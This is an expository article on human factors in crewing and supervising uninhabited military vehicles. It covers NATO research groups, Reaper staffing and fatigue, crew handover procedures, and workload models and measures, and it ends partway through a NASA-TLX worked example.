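# Human factors in crewing, supervising and training operators of uninhabited military vehicles

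## Uninhabited vehicles and the people who operate them

An uninhabited military vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or submersible that armed forces use with no person on board. In the air, the best-known example in service is the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven aircraft with a wingspan of about 20 metres, which a pilot and a sensor operator operate from a ground control station. On land, Ukrainian forces haul supplies and bring back the wounded with the THeMIS, a tracked carrier about the size of a small car, made by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics. At sea, Ukrainian crews have attacked Russian warships with the Magura V5, a low speedboat that they steer over a satellite link. Below the surface, several navies send the torpedo-shaped REMUS along a programmed track to search the seabed for mines.

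Military usage has generally excluded missiles and shells from the category of uninhabited vehicles, although a cruise missile also has nobody aboard. Small attack drones that a pilot flies into the target through video goggles are a borderline case. Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how to design both the machines and the work to suit people. In this field, these drones have more in common with the Reaper than with the missile, because a person steers them for the whole flight. They therefore raise the same questions as the Reaper about skill, attention and crew.

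Uninhabited vehicles still need people to plan routes, launch them, watch the pictures, repair damage and answer for what happens. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, wrote that there are "no truly uninhabited systems" because an operator always stays involved in some way. They argued that reconnaissance information is incomplete, so someone has to judge what it means. They also argued that decision software was brittle, because its designers fixed the rules in advance and it failed in circumstances they had not foreseen, and that a machine could not appreciate the consequences of lethal force. Their remarks about software describe the technology of 2006 and are now dated. Law and military command require a person to answer for the use of force, and better software does not by itself remove that requirement.

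### Steering a vehicle and supervising one

Suppose a brigade sends a small uninhabited aircraft to see whether the enemy is repairing a bridge ten kilometres beyond the brigade's lines. Under teleoperation, the operator directly steers a vehicle or its sensor from a distance, movement by movement. The operator flies the aircraft with a stick, holding its height, correcting for wind and turning at the river, then swings the camera onto the bridge. These tasks keep the operator's hands and eyes busy from launch to landing.

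Supervisory control means giving goals or plans to automation, monitoring what it does, and stepping in when needed. For the same flight, the operator marks the bridge on a digital map, draws a boundary round an air-defence site, sets a height and a time of arrival, and approves the route the software proposes. The autopilot flies the route while the operator checks progress, studies the pictures as they arrive, and intervenes if cloud hides the bridge or a column of trucks on the approach road turns out to matter more.

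Real missions mix the two. An operator may leave the flying to the autopilot and still point the camera by hand, so it makes more sense to classify control by task than by vehicle. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later NATO report, Draper and van Breda described the supervisor's job as making sure that automated events happen at the right moment and managing unexpected changes to the plan. They also expected that vehicles would go on to make some choices outside the plan. The operator would then have to judge quickly whether such a choice suited the mission.

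Workload is one of two concepts that describe how demanding such work is. It is the demand that tasks place on an operator relative to the attention and effort they have available. The same flight to the bridge can therefore impose different workloads on two operators, or on one operator at the start and end of a shift. An autopilot removes one demand, while a second aircraft or a commander asking for grid references over the radio adds another.

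Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of events. The American engineer Mica Endsley described it in 1995 as having three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what comes next. At the bridge, the operator perceives two lorries loaded with steel sections and a battery at 40 per cent. The operator understands that the lorries are part of a bridging unit and that 40 per cent is barely enough for a flight home into the wind. The operator then predicts that vehicles could be crossing by nightfall and that the aircraft must turn back within five minutes. A pilot on board would feel the headwind, but a remote operator has to get it from a display. An operator who reads the battery figure correctly but doesn't understand what it means for the flight home can still lose the aircraft.

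### Force multiplication

Armed forces want supervisory control largely because they hope it will provide force multiplication, the military term for getting more effect from the same number of personnel. For uninhabited vehicles, the term has come to mean the goal of moving from several people per vehicle to several vehicles per person.

The usual measure is the operator-to-vehicle ratio, the number of operators divided by the number of vehicles they control at the same time. Draper and colleagues illustrated the aim with a change from three operators on one vehicle (3:1) to one operator on three (1:3). Nine people can operate three vehicles at 3:1 and twenty-seven at 1:3, a ninefold gain. Teleoperation cannot achieve this, because a person steering one vehicle by hand has to leave the others parked, circling or adrift. Controlling more vehicles than there are operators therefore requires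 vehicles that can carry on unattended for a while.

The ratio of operators to vehicles counts only the people at the controls at one moment. It leaves out mechanics, image analysts and relief crews, so a force that improved its ratio ninefold would not cut its payroll ninefold. A demonstration at 1:3 shows that one person had charge of three vehicles, but how well that person ran them must be measured separately.

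Draper and colleagues also saw a less obvious way to multiply a force. If operating a vehicle requires more general skills, and those skills carry over from one vehicle to the next, commanders can draw operators from a much broader pool. This helps even if the ratio of operators to vehicles stays the same.

### NATO's Human Factors and Medicine Panel

Much of the international research on these questions has been done through the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) Panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization, a network of some 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts. The panel's initials appear in the names of its groups. Vehicles are a small part of its work, and it also runs groups on blast injury, chemical defence, diet and the retention of personnel.

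How the panel sets up its groups has shaped the evidence they produced. According to the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024), a new activity needs the support of at least four nations, then the panel's unanimous agreement, then the approval of the organisation's board. An untested idea may first go to an exploratory team, which assesses whether it merits further work. A full research task group lasts three years at most. The participating nations support the work, mostly by contributing their own researchers' time and equipment, so a group has no central budget to commission the experiments it wants.

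The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems* (2012) traces the people who brought uninhabited vehicles to the panel back to 1988, when the US Air Force's European research office sponsored conferences on the "Human-Electronic Crew", meaning pilots and cockpit software working as one team. Their first NATO task group on uninhabited vehicles was HFM-078. Seven countries took part: Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and Sweden, which was not then a NATO member.

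HFM-078's terms of reference gave it the objective of augmenting the force by using uninhabited vehicles as force multipliers. The accompanying list of problems was long. It included the best distribution of tasks, collaboration between crewed and uncrewed vehicles, flexible levels of automation, the best operator-to-vehicle ratio, ways of assessing the operator's condition during a mission, and interfaces that adapt to the operator. At a workshop in Leiden in 2003 the group reduced this to five issues:

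- theoretical frameworks for design
- "systems of systems", meaning many vehicles and stations that share information and hand over control
- automation that cooperates with its operator
- controls and displays
- the integration of people with automation

The group later added a chapter on scenarios and military relevance. Draper and colleagues issued the introduction and conclusions in September 2006, and the group held a closing symposium in Biarritz the same year. The full report came out in 2007.

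The group wrote "uninhabited" where others wrote "unmanned", to acknowledge that women and men serve equally in the armed forces. The newer word also describes the vehicle more precisely, since no one is aboard, but it can mislead readers about the whole system, which the group says always includes people.

HFM-170, which ran from 2008 to 2011, focused more narrowly on how one operator should supervise several vehicles, some of them highly autonomous. The panel told its members to spend less time discussing research papers and more time building and demonstrating technology. They agreed on fifteen technology demonstrations in eight countries, the original seven plus Portugal. The vehicles included aircraft, ground robots and boats, and the topics ranged from several people sharing one aircraft to a single operator directing a swarm, a large group of vehicles that coordinate among themselves.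 Members met about every six months, usually around a demonstration in the host country. Many of the demonstrations were live tests with real vehicles.

The group tried hard to make the work joint. For each demonstration, the host country filled in a grid showing how much outside involvement it wanted in planning, execution and analysis, and the other countries then declared their interest. Draper and van Breda acknowledged obstacles including clashing schedules, international restrictions, the lack of extra money and each researcher's duty to a national programme. Nations collaborated fully only once, when the Netherlands and the United States pooled resources in a single demonstration. The fifteen demonstrations are therefore best read as fifteen national projects. They used different vehicles, tasks and measures, so their results cannot be combined as if they were repeated runs of one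 experiment.

An invitation-only workshop for about fifty researchers, held in Prague on 8–10 May 2012, brought together thirteen of the demonstrators. Hendrik-Jan van Veen of TNO, the Dutch applied research institute, wrote the evaluation. He admired the event but noted that every demonstrator took the point of view of the operator's workstation and dealt with positioning vehicles or observing with them. He asked about the supervisor of an autonomous fuel convoy, about soldiers who encounter a vehicle that someone elsewhere is supervising, and about vehicles that designate targets or fire weapons. He also wanted models to help engineers during design, and operators during a mission, decide how to divide the tasks.

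Van Veen's boldest suggestion was that the idea of a system being uninhabited "will simply be a disappearing notion", and that researchers should turn to the interaction between people and automated processes of every kind. The panel has moved a long way in that direction. In 2018 it held a symposium on human-autonomy teaming, the study of people and automated systems that cooperate on a shared objective and adjust to each other. By 2024 human-autonomy teaming was one of the panel's four declared main interests, and none of its group titles in that year's programme contained "uninhabited" or "unmanned".

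NATO continued to study the older questions, however. In May 2018 a task group under a different panel of the NATO Science and Technology Organization, System Analysis and Studies, published *Robots Underpinning Future NATO Operations* (2018), on military robots on the ground, in the air and in water. Its editors, Václav Hlaváč and Michal Reinštein of the Czech Technical University in Prague, revisited HFM-078's list of issues under the headings of control, sensors and systems. They also included a short chapter on fan-out, the estimated number of vehicles one operator can control effectively.

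Several of the Human Factors and Medicine Panel's recent groups are relevant to operators, even where their titles do not mention vehicles. HFM-330 studied meaningful human control over systems based on artificial intelligence, which means, roughly, that people keep enough understanding and influence to remain responsible for what a system does. NATO released the group's report on 14 January 2026, and GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes its theme as the balance between human decision-making and growing autonomy. HFM-332, in progress in 2024, dealt with autonomous transport and medical systems for evacuating casualties, who are aboard the vehicle on the return trip but unfit to drive it.

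In 2024 the panel also held a symposium in Amsterdam, HFM-377, on meaningful human control in information warfare. One of its papers, *Team Metrics* (2024), concerned ways to monitor the performance of several people who jointly control several uninhabited aircraft. Unlike the single-supervisor arrangement in HFM-170, joint control raises questions about coordination that a ratio of operators to vehicles cannot capture.

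Swarms are now a research subject of their own, and an exploratory team, HFM-SCI-ET-219, worked on human-swarm interaction through 2024 with the Systems Concepts and Integration Panel. According to the Royal Military Academy's *HFM-SCI-ET-219*, members were to bring together what swarm algorithms make controllable, what researchers already know about interfaces for automation, and what military operators say they need. The team was expected to propose a full task group.

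A task group on that subject, led jointly by the United States and Sweden, met in Prague in April 2026. It aims to produce guidelines for the command, control, design and operation of swarms across NATO forces. Kohler, in *TPS, NATO partner to guide human-drone swarm interaction*, reports that one participant, Major Richard Agbeyibor of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, thinks nobody can directly control each of dozens or hundreds of vehicles. The operator has to state an objective and leave the execution to software, which is called intent-based control. It extends supervisory control, because the commander of a swarm may never see a route, whereas the operator at the bridge still approved one. It also complicates testing, because the same order can produce different behaviour on different days. The school's answer is to test the operator and the swarm as a single unit.

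Another group, HFM-SCI-430, covers human-machine teaming across domains such as air, land and sea, and across distributed military networks. The Royal Military Academy's *HFM-SCI-430 on Multi-domain Human-machine teaming across distributed military networks* lists one Belgian member as participating from 11 November 2025, with no end date.

The practical problems have remained connected in much the same way for two decades, although the titles have changed. How a force divides the work of a mission determines the size of the crew and the workload of each member. Workload limits how many vehicles one person can supervise. Automation can raise that limit by taking over tasks, but somebody then has to monitor the automation, and the displays and controls determine whether that person can follow what it is doing and intervene in time. Weapons add decisions for which a commander or operator must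 answer. A force has to settle all this before it knows what an operator's job consists of, and therefore whom to select and what to teach them.

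## Crew roles, shifts and handovers

A force that operates a vehicle around the clock has to staff the same crew positions at night and during school holidays, and it has to hand the vehicle from one crew to the next without losing it. How hard this is depends on who is in the crew, which varies a great deal between vehicles.

### Three crews

Two people operate an MQ-9 Reaper in flight. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a pilot, usually an officer, who flies the aircraft, and an enlisted sensor operator, who controls the cameras and other sensors. Under the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the sensor operator also warns the pilot about other aircraft, worsening weather and high ground. During a landing approach, the sensor operator calls for the pilot to abandon the landing if the speed or rate of descent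 goes outside fixed limits, then checks that the pilot has set the controls to climb.

The same rules let one qualified pilot operate the aircraft alone when it is above 2,000 feet and outside the critical phases of flight. Critical phases require someone in both seats, and when the crew fires a weapon, a sensor operator has to handle the laser. The ratio of crew to aircraft can therefore change between 2:1 and 1:1 several times during one flight.

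A third crew member, the mission intelligence coordinator, has no flight controls. The coordinator passes information and requests between the two operators, the image analysts and the troops or headquarters they support.

For most of the Reaper's history, a launch and recovery crew stationed near the runway overseas handled takeoff and landing over a direct radio link, while a separate crew in the United States flew the rest of the flight by satellite. This kept most operators at home but still required people abroad, which counted against the Reaper when US special operations forces were looking for a new armed aircraft. According to AVweb's *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander*, Lieutenant General James Slife, then their air commander, valued its 32-hour endurance but objected to the support it needed.

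The US Air Force has begun to drop the separate crew for take-off and landing. *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW* (O'Shea, 2026) describes this change in the 11th Attack Squadron at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, which used to teach manual take-offs and landings. The squadron flew its last sorties over the old radio link on 22 May 2025 and entered combat on 13 October. The aircraft now takes off and lands automatically, and one squadron controls it by satellite from start to finish. The squadron's director of operations told O'Shea that it had become "a lot bigger", since it now works around the clock on sorties that can last more than 20 hours.

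In a Ukrainian attack-drone team, the pilot also does repairs. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, interviewed an analyst with the callsign "Alex" from Typhoon, a National Guard special forces unit that works only with uninhabited systems. Each pilot flies one small drone by video. Alex wants pilots with some engineering skill, because at the front they have to find faults and get crashed drones flying again. The unit's engineers modify the drones. Alex works out which radio and video frequencies Russian jamming has left open and passes them to the pilots. When a pilot loses control ten minutes into a flight, Alex examines the frequencies, altitude and route, and looks for a pattern across many such losses. Someone also has to fit the explosive charge, and on many sorties another pilot watches the target from a second drone.

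Because these drones rarely come back, much of the maintenance work is assembling replacements. The team's workload grows with the number of attacks it makes, whereas a Reaper unit's grows with its flying hours.

An explosive boat such as the Magura V5 is expendable, like the small drone, but its voyage can last as long as a Reaper's sortie. With a range of about 450 nautical miles and a cruising speed of 22 knots, it can run for some 20 hours, which is too long for one person to steer by hand. A shore party has to prepare, arm and launch the boat. Operators have to take turns steering it over the satellite link, and somebody has to plan a course past enemy patrols and keep track of the target. If several boats attack together, a commander has to time their runs. On a short trip, one person might do two of these jobs. The boat has an advantage over an aircraft at shift changes because it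 can stop.

### From two seats to 170 people

Suppose one aircraft has to stay on station all week, which is 168 hours. If a crew is available for 32 hours a week after leave and training, the patrol needs 168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 crews. With a pilot and a sensor operator in each crew, that comes to 10.5 people, or 15.75 with an intelligence coordinator. The ratio of console operators to aircraft is 2:1 throughout. If briefings and office duties take another eight hours a week from each crew, the patrol needs seven crews. These figures exclude the people who fuel and repair the aircraft and analyse its images.

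An aircraft with a pilot on board rarely presents this problem, because it has to land when its crew is tired. Lieutenant Colonel Rob Perrin, a former navigator about to retrain on the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that duty-hour rules limit an uninhabited aircraft's crew, but only fuel limits the aircraft itself. A fresh crew therefore takes over and the flight continues. He concluded that an uninhabited aircraft needs more people per sortie than one with a crew on board.

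Published staffing figures are higher than those in the illustrative case. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) lists ten pilots, ten sensor operators and ten mission coordinators for one continuous patrol, plus four pilots and four sensor operators for launch and recovery. Ten pilots sharing the 168 hours in a week would each average under 17 hours of flying. Part of the gap is probably due to overlap between the patrol's four aircraft, because two crews have to work while a replacement flies out to relieve the aircraft on station. The full list, which includes 77 maintenance staff and 30 people to process the video, exceeds 200 people.

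Other counts for the same family of aircraft vary widely because they cover different things. In *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018), the US general Steven Kwast said that operating one uninhabited aircraft took about ten people at any given time, compared with roughly 1.5 for a crewed aircraft. An Air Force spokesman quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, written while the Predator was still in service, gave about 170 for a whole Predator or Reaper patrol. For the Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance aircraft, the figure was about 260, including some 160 image analysts. The number of analysts, who made up more than half of the total, depended on how many pictures the aircraft sent back, so better flight controls would not have reduced it. The Air Force Reserve Command counted more than 30 occupations behind each patrol, including weather forecasters,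 when the Air Force was flying 60 patrols a day.

Three Reaper patrols at 170 people each employ 510. On the Guardian's figures, 60 of them are pilots and sensor operators for the main part of the flight. If one operator could supervise all three aircraft, one seat would need filling instead of six and, by a rough estimate, ten people could do the work of 60. That improvement would be well worth having, but if the support staff stayed the same, the total would fall only from 510 to 460, or by about a tenth.

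Remotely piloted surveillance aircraft need a large workforce, but their personnel costs can still be lower than those of crewed aircraft. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that they were lower both per aircraft and per flying hour. The remotely piloted aircraft fly far more, which spreads the cost of their people over many more hours. Overall staffing did not fall, because commanders kept asking for more surveillance patrols and the armed forces used the gain in efficiency to provide them.

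### Shifts, fatigue and shortages

Demand for crews also exceeded supply. The US Air Force flew 33 continuous patrols in 2008 and 60 in 2015. According to GAO, the service had 1,320 Predator and Reaper pilots for 1,652 funded posts in September 2019, a shortfall of 20 per cent, and 919 sensor operators for 1,277 posts, a shortfall of 28 per cent. It had added more than 400 pilots in four years but had created new posts about as quickly.

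The shortage partly sustained itself. When experienced people left, the squadrons had fewer to spare as instructors, and the remaining instructors had more work, which gave them a reason to leave too. At the largest Reaper training unit, at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, only 82 of 141 sensor-operator instructor posts were filled in September 2019. Private contractors were meanwhile offering experienced sensor operators more than $100,000 a year.

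In 2019, GAO held 14 focus groups at three bases with 64 pilots and 41 sensor operators. Most squadrons changed shifts every five to eight weeks, and participants in 12 groups named the frequent rotation as a main difficulty. Participants in 12 groups reported trouble getting enough sleep, and those in 13 said shift work had harmed their family or social life. At weekends, people on the midnight shift could either stay on their working hours and miss their families, or switch back to spend time with them and start the next week exhausted.

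Twelve groups also blamed the workplace for damage to backs, necks, eyes or hearing. In all 14, participants found it hard to stay fit.

These results show which complaints were common, but not what percentage of crews were dangerously tired, because GAO counted groups in which a theme came up, did not choose a representative sample and did not measure anyone's sleep or flying. Crew members' own reports of their rest were hardly better data. Air Force rules require them to rest before a flight and to report when they have not, but health officials at one base told GAO that crews often misreported their rest. One focus group agreed, explaining that they did not want to leave colleagues with the extra work. Understaffing therefore gives crews a reason to hide the fatigue it causes.

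Operators' complaints changed little between 2011 and 2019, which makes them harder to dismiss. A 2011 study at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine found that operators most often blamed their stress on long hours, too few staff, changing shifts, remote bases and badly designed workstations. In GAO's 2014 inquiry, pilots in seven of ten focus groups reported disrupted sleep and family life.

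What crews see and do may also cause burnout, the exhaustion and detachment that build up under prolonged stress at work. Participants in 13 of the 14 groups said that witnessing or causing violence affected them psychologically. One said that an F-16 pilot drops a bomb and leaves, while a Reaper crew may watch a person for hours beforehand and examine the body afterwards. In a questionnaire, 66 of the 105 participants said the Air Force had never assessed their stress and fatigue in the job.

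The 2026 review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* describes preliminary evidence that operators who carry out strikes experience more burnout and moral distress than those who only conduct surveillance, although the two groups may not differ in diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. If that holds up, rotating crews between strike and surveillance work might help in a way that longer rest periods cannot, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to base a roster on.

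The US Air Force began a large programme of changes in 2015, after collecting nearly 2,500 comments from its remote crews and their support staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the plan included up to 3,000 more personnel, twice as many squadrons, new bases and a new wing (the level of command above a squadron). The service opened a Reaper operation at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina to give people more choice of where to live. It also created a medal for remote crews, allowed them to log combat time and temporarily reduced the number of patrols.

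Some of the reforms had largely not been put into practice. By June 2019 the Air Force described the programme as an "almost 90 percent solution", but GAO found that the programme office sometimes marked tasks "complete" when it had passed them to somebody else. The office had also marked the new wing as complete, though it did not exist. One initiative called for crews to stay on the same shift for four to six months, in line with advice from health specialists at Creech that the body needs months to adjust, but the squadrons GAO visited were still rotating shifts every five to eight weeks.

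Special pay and bonuses seem to have worked better, at least for a time. After the service introduced them, the share of eligible first-term sensor operators who re-enlisted rose from 42 per cent (35 of 84) in fiscal year 2017 to 64 per cent (77 of 120) in the first part of fiscal year 2019. Other things also changed in those years, and senior sensor operators told GAO the bonuses were too small to affect their decisions.

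The most ambitious reform was the "combat-to-dwell" policy of January 2017. Crews who fly combat missions from their home base had never qualified for the recovery periods that follow an overseas deployment. Under the new policy, a unit would at any given time either fly combat missions or spend time on training, leave and education. The Air Force planned to apply it fully in 2024. In the staffing calculation, the policy reduces the hours each crew is available, so more crews are needed. A unit that spent a quarter of the year away from combat would need seven crews instead of 5.25 for the same patrol, an increase of a third.

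The Air Force created the promised wing in 2025 by turning an existing group into the 25th Attack Wing and putting all its conventional Reaper operations under it. According to the wing, its 42nd Attack Squadron, inactive since January 2020, was reactivated on 18 September 2025. Together with the former training squadron at Creech, that adds two combat squadrons. They will ease the strain on crews only if commanders do not use them to fly more patrols, as they did with earlier gains.

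### Handing over control

Round-the-clock work also requires frequent changes of crew. With three eight-hour shifts and two seats, one patrol has six changes of operator a day, or 42 a week. When a separate crew launches and lands the aircraft, each sortie adds two transfers between control stations.

Draper and colleagues, summarising HFM-078's work in 2006, called handover one of the most complex and risky phases of operating an uninhabited vehicle. This was an expert judgement, and they gave no accident rate to support it. They reasoned that control may shift to a new person, place and equipment at the same moment, so many settings can change at once. Transfers between dissimilar stations are especially difficult, because a setting on one may have no exact equivalent on the other.

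A shift change inside one station is the simpler kind of handover. The US Air Force requires a separate briefing for each seat and forbids the crew to hold both briefings at the same time. Only one person changes at a time, so somebody who knows the situation is always watching the aircraft. The incoming pilot in command decides whether the change is safe.

A transfer between stations, for example from a launch crew to a mission crew, takes more preparation:

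1. Brief. The launch pilot tells the mission pilot how the aircraft is equipped, which faults are outstanding and what to check in flight. They also need a common understanding of the weather, fuel, mission, diversion airfields and the route the aircraft will follow by itself if it loses contact.
2. Synchronise the stations. The receiving station needs working data and voice links to the aircraft and, where the links are encrypted, the right keys. The crews may also have to coordinate with an outside headquarters.
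3. Match the settings. The receiving crew works through a checklist aloud, one member reading each item and the other answering, until its controls agree with the current state of the aircraft. A lever in the wrong position can shut off the fuel as control passes, which is how a US border-patrol Predator B came to crash in Arizona in 2006.
4. Transfer. At an agreed moment the launch crew gives up control and the mission crew takes it. Before this the receiving pilot must know the condition of both the aircraft and the station.
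5. Confirm. The receiving crew checks that the aircraft is responding and that its data are current, then announces that it has control. The launch crew should keep watching until it hears this.

Crews are tempted to save time at the third step by having somebody else set up the station, but the U.S. Air Force tells them to avoid this as far as possible. A squadron commander may authorise it under published local procedures. The receiving pilot is still responsible for every item, including those a colleague has reported as done.

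HFM-078 called for initial and refresher training for everyone involved, a handover procedure agreed by crews while planning the mission, and checklists already tested for both normal and abnormal conditions. Its central requirement was that the operator gaining control have at least the same situation awareness as the one giving it up. In the bridge example, the new operator would have to know before taking over that the aircraft must turn back within five minutes.

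This standard is hard to apply, because the outgoing operator may have watched the same road for eight hours while the incoming one has had only a short briefing, perhaps over a voice link. It is also too low when the outgoing operator is exhausted and has missed something, since the newcomer could meet it and still be wrong. Draper and colleagues partly addressed this by advising incoming operators to aim for prediction, the highest level of awareness. Before handing over the controls, a crew can test this by asking the newcomer what they expect to happen in the next half hour.

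Canada staged a live handover as one of HFM-170's demonstrations. A live handover tests the links, equipment and crew procedures together, but a demonstration with only a few handovers is a poor guide to reliability. If one handover in a hundred went wrong, a short trial would probably miss the problem, while a patrol with 42 handovers a week would have a failure about every 17 days.

Shephard Media's *Royal Navy helicopter crews transfer control of UAS in European first* describes a more recent handover, in which crews from 744 Naval Air Squadron used ordinary tablet computers and digital radios to send mission instructions to an uninhabited aircraft and transfer control of it between helicopters in flight. They had completed only a short training programme. The defence company QinetiQ funded the project, and Unmanned Systems Technology (2023) quotes a participant who called the demonstration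 "hugely successful", though this is no substitute for a measured error rate. Automation flew the aircraft, and the crews handed over the authority to give it tasks. That leaves fewer levers to match, but the receiving crew still has to know what the aircraft has already been told to do.

Automatic take-off and landing removes some handovers. A Reaper squadron that controls the aircraft by satellite from take-off to landing no longer needs to take it over from a launch crew and hand it back, although its own operators still hand over to each other every shift. Under the 2023 rules, the pilot in charge of the launch and recovery team must still review the aircraft's maintenance records and pass on any faults, regardless of who controls the take-off.

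## What loads an operator and how workload is measured

*Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) describes how the US Army divided the work on its Hunter and Shadow reconnaissance aircraft among four people. One operator flew the aircraft while a second ran the camera, a third person handled take-off and landing, and a fourth commanded the mission. The Army intended to combine the flying and camera jobs, then have one operator do both for several vehicles. Whether one person can cope depends partly on the amount of work and partly on which tasks occur at the same time.

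### The parts of the job

Suppose one operator does everything on the flight to the bridge. Steering occupies the eyes and a hand. Watching the video also occupies the eyes, and the operator has to recognise objects such as a lorry under a camouflage net. Navigating means matching a map to the camera picture, which takes spatial thinking. The radio uses the ears, the voice and memory for words. System checks are short, repeated glances at the battery and the data link. Deciding whether the trucks on the approach road matter more than the bridge takes reasoning and memory that the other tasks also need, though it occupies no particular sense.

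Matching a camera view to a map can be difficult. Wickens and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Gugerty and Brooks in which operators used a north-up map and a camera view facing another direction to work out which side of a building a car park was on. At some camera headings, such as 120 degrees, they were right less than half the time, even though they had no other task.

In a 2017 NASA report, *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Hooey, Kaber and colleagues sorted the causes of workload into the environment, the task, the equipment and the operator. Fog over the river, a tight deadline, a poor data link and lack of practice would each make the bridge flight more demanding. They also divided mental load into the effort of perceiving, processing information and responding. This division helps designers because a clearer picture makes perceiving easier but does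 little for an operator who can already see the trucks and can't decide what to do about them.

### Why some tasks interfere more than others

Psychologists have explained interference between tasks in several ways. Under single-channel theory, a person works on one thing at a time, so doing two tasks together takes at least as long as doing them one after the other. Under single-resource theory, all tasks share a limited supply of attention, so a person can do two easy tasks at once but performs worse when their combined demand exceeds the supply.

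Multiple-resource theory, which the American psychologist Christopher Wickens did much to develop, divides attention into partly separate resources. Seeing and hearing draw on different resources to some extent, as do spatial and verbal thinking, and perceiving and acting. Sharp central vision is also partly separate from the peripheral vision that people use to keep their bearings. A driver can therefore follow the news far more easily on the radio than in a newspaper, even if the words are identical. In a 1992 experiment by Liu and Wickens, searching a display for information disrupted a spatial task, predicting positions, more than it disrupted mental arithmetic.

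*A Cognitive Model of the Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wickens, Bagnall and colleagues, 2011) scores these conflicts between demands for the crew of the MQ-1 Predator, from 0 for no conflict to 1 for the greatest possible conflict. Watching two displays scores 1.0 if they are far apart and 0.8 if they are close together. Looking while listening scores 0.7, listening while speaking 0.8, and listening while working a control by hand 0.4. To predict interference between two tasks, the model multiplies their conflict score by 2.83, so that demand and conflict carry equal weight, and adds the demands of both tasks.

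For example, two monitoring tasks that each place a demand of 2 on the eyes have a predicted interference of 4 + (2.83 × 1.0), or 6.8, when they are on separate screens. Moving the screens together reduces this to 6.3, and replacing one display with a sound of equal demand instead reduces it to 6.0, although the amount of work is the same in all three cases. The modellers estimated the conflict values from earlier research and had not yet checked the Predator model against the performance of crews in a simulator.

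### One aircraft or two

Dixon, Wickens and Chang tested what happens when one person does the merged Army job with one aircraft and with two. They published the experiment in *Human Factors* in 2005, and a 2003 report by Wickens and colleagues describes it in full. The participants were 36 student pilots, 34 of them men, all with at least a private licence. Each flew one simulated mission with one aircraft and another with two, and each aircraft had its own monitor, joystick and keypad. A mission had ten legs of five to eight minutes.

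At the end of every leg, the pilot circled a known target, zoomed in and answered a question about it, such as how many tanks stood nearby. During each leg, the pilot also looked for one camouflaged bunker and watched four gauges for faults, which disappeared after about 30 seconds if nobody noticed them.

The researchers divided the pilots into three groups of 12. The first steered by hand and got all its information visually. The second also steered by hand but heard an alarm for each fault and spoken instructions. The third read its instructions and watched the gauges like the first, but typed in the coordinates of the next target and let an autopilot fly there. The automation was simple even for 2003, and it never failed.

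| Result | Aircraft | By hand | By hand, with sound | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bunkers found | One | 57% | 45% | 92% |
| | Two | 40% | 28% | 79% |
| Faults noticed | One | 85% | 92% | 93% |
| | Two | 73% | 98% | 83% |
| Seconds to notice a fault | One | 7.2 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| | Two | 10.9 | 3.9 | 11.2 |

Pilots who heard alarms noticed faults in about half the time the other groups took, or less. Adding a second aircraft barely affected them but slowed the other groups by about three seconds. The alarms did not help pilots search for bunkers, and the lower figures in that column are within the range of chance.

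The autopilot had the opposite effect. Pilots found far more bunkers but were no quicker to notice faults, because they still had to look at the gauges. Part of the improvement came from straighter flying, since pilots who steered by hand sometimes strayed too far to bring a bunker into view. But even when Wickens and colleagues counted only the bunkers that crossed the screen, pilots with two aircraft found 79 per cent on autopilot and 52 per cent by hand. Pilots on autopilot no longer had to follow the map, so they could keep watching the camera image.

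Every theory explained part of the results. When tasks on the two monitors overlapped, pilots generally took longer than if they had done them one after the other, which suggests that switching itself took time. Adding up the demands of the tasks predicted the search results well, with a correlation of 0.93, but barely predicted how fast pilots noticed faults (0.18), because a simple sum doesn't distinguish between seeing and hearing. Both correlations are based on only six combinations of group and number of aircraft.

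In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, alarms helped little while pilots were absorbed in examining a target. This time the researchers offered small cash prizes and the problem largely went away, so they concluded that pilots had been choosing to ignore the alarm. That is plausible, but they did not test it by offering prizes to only some of the pilots.

The researchers gave "only a very qualified 'yes'" to the question of whether one operator could control two aircraft. Pilots reached the known targets and reported on them as accurately with two aircraft as with one, but they missed more of what they had not been told to expect. The simulator also made flying easier, because speed and height were fixed, there was no wind, and an unattended aircraft flew straight on.

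### Measuring workload

Nobody can observe workload directly, so researchers infer it from what operators report, how well they perform, how their bodies react and how they spend their time. These measures can disagree, and each has weaknesses.

The best-known rating scale is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, where a high number means a poor one. The operator then goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a factor is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. The score is the weighted average:

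Score = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15

An operator who has just finished a busy surveillance flight might answer as follows.

| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Performance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,000 |

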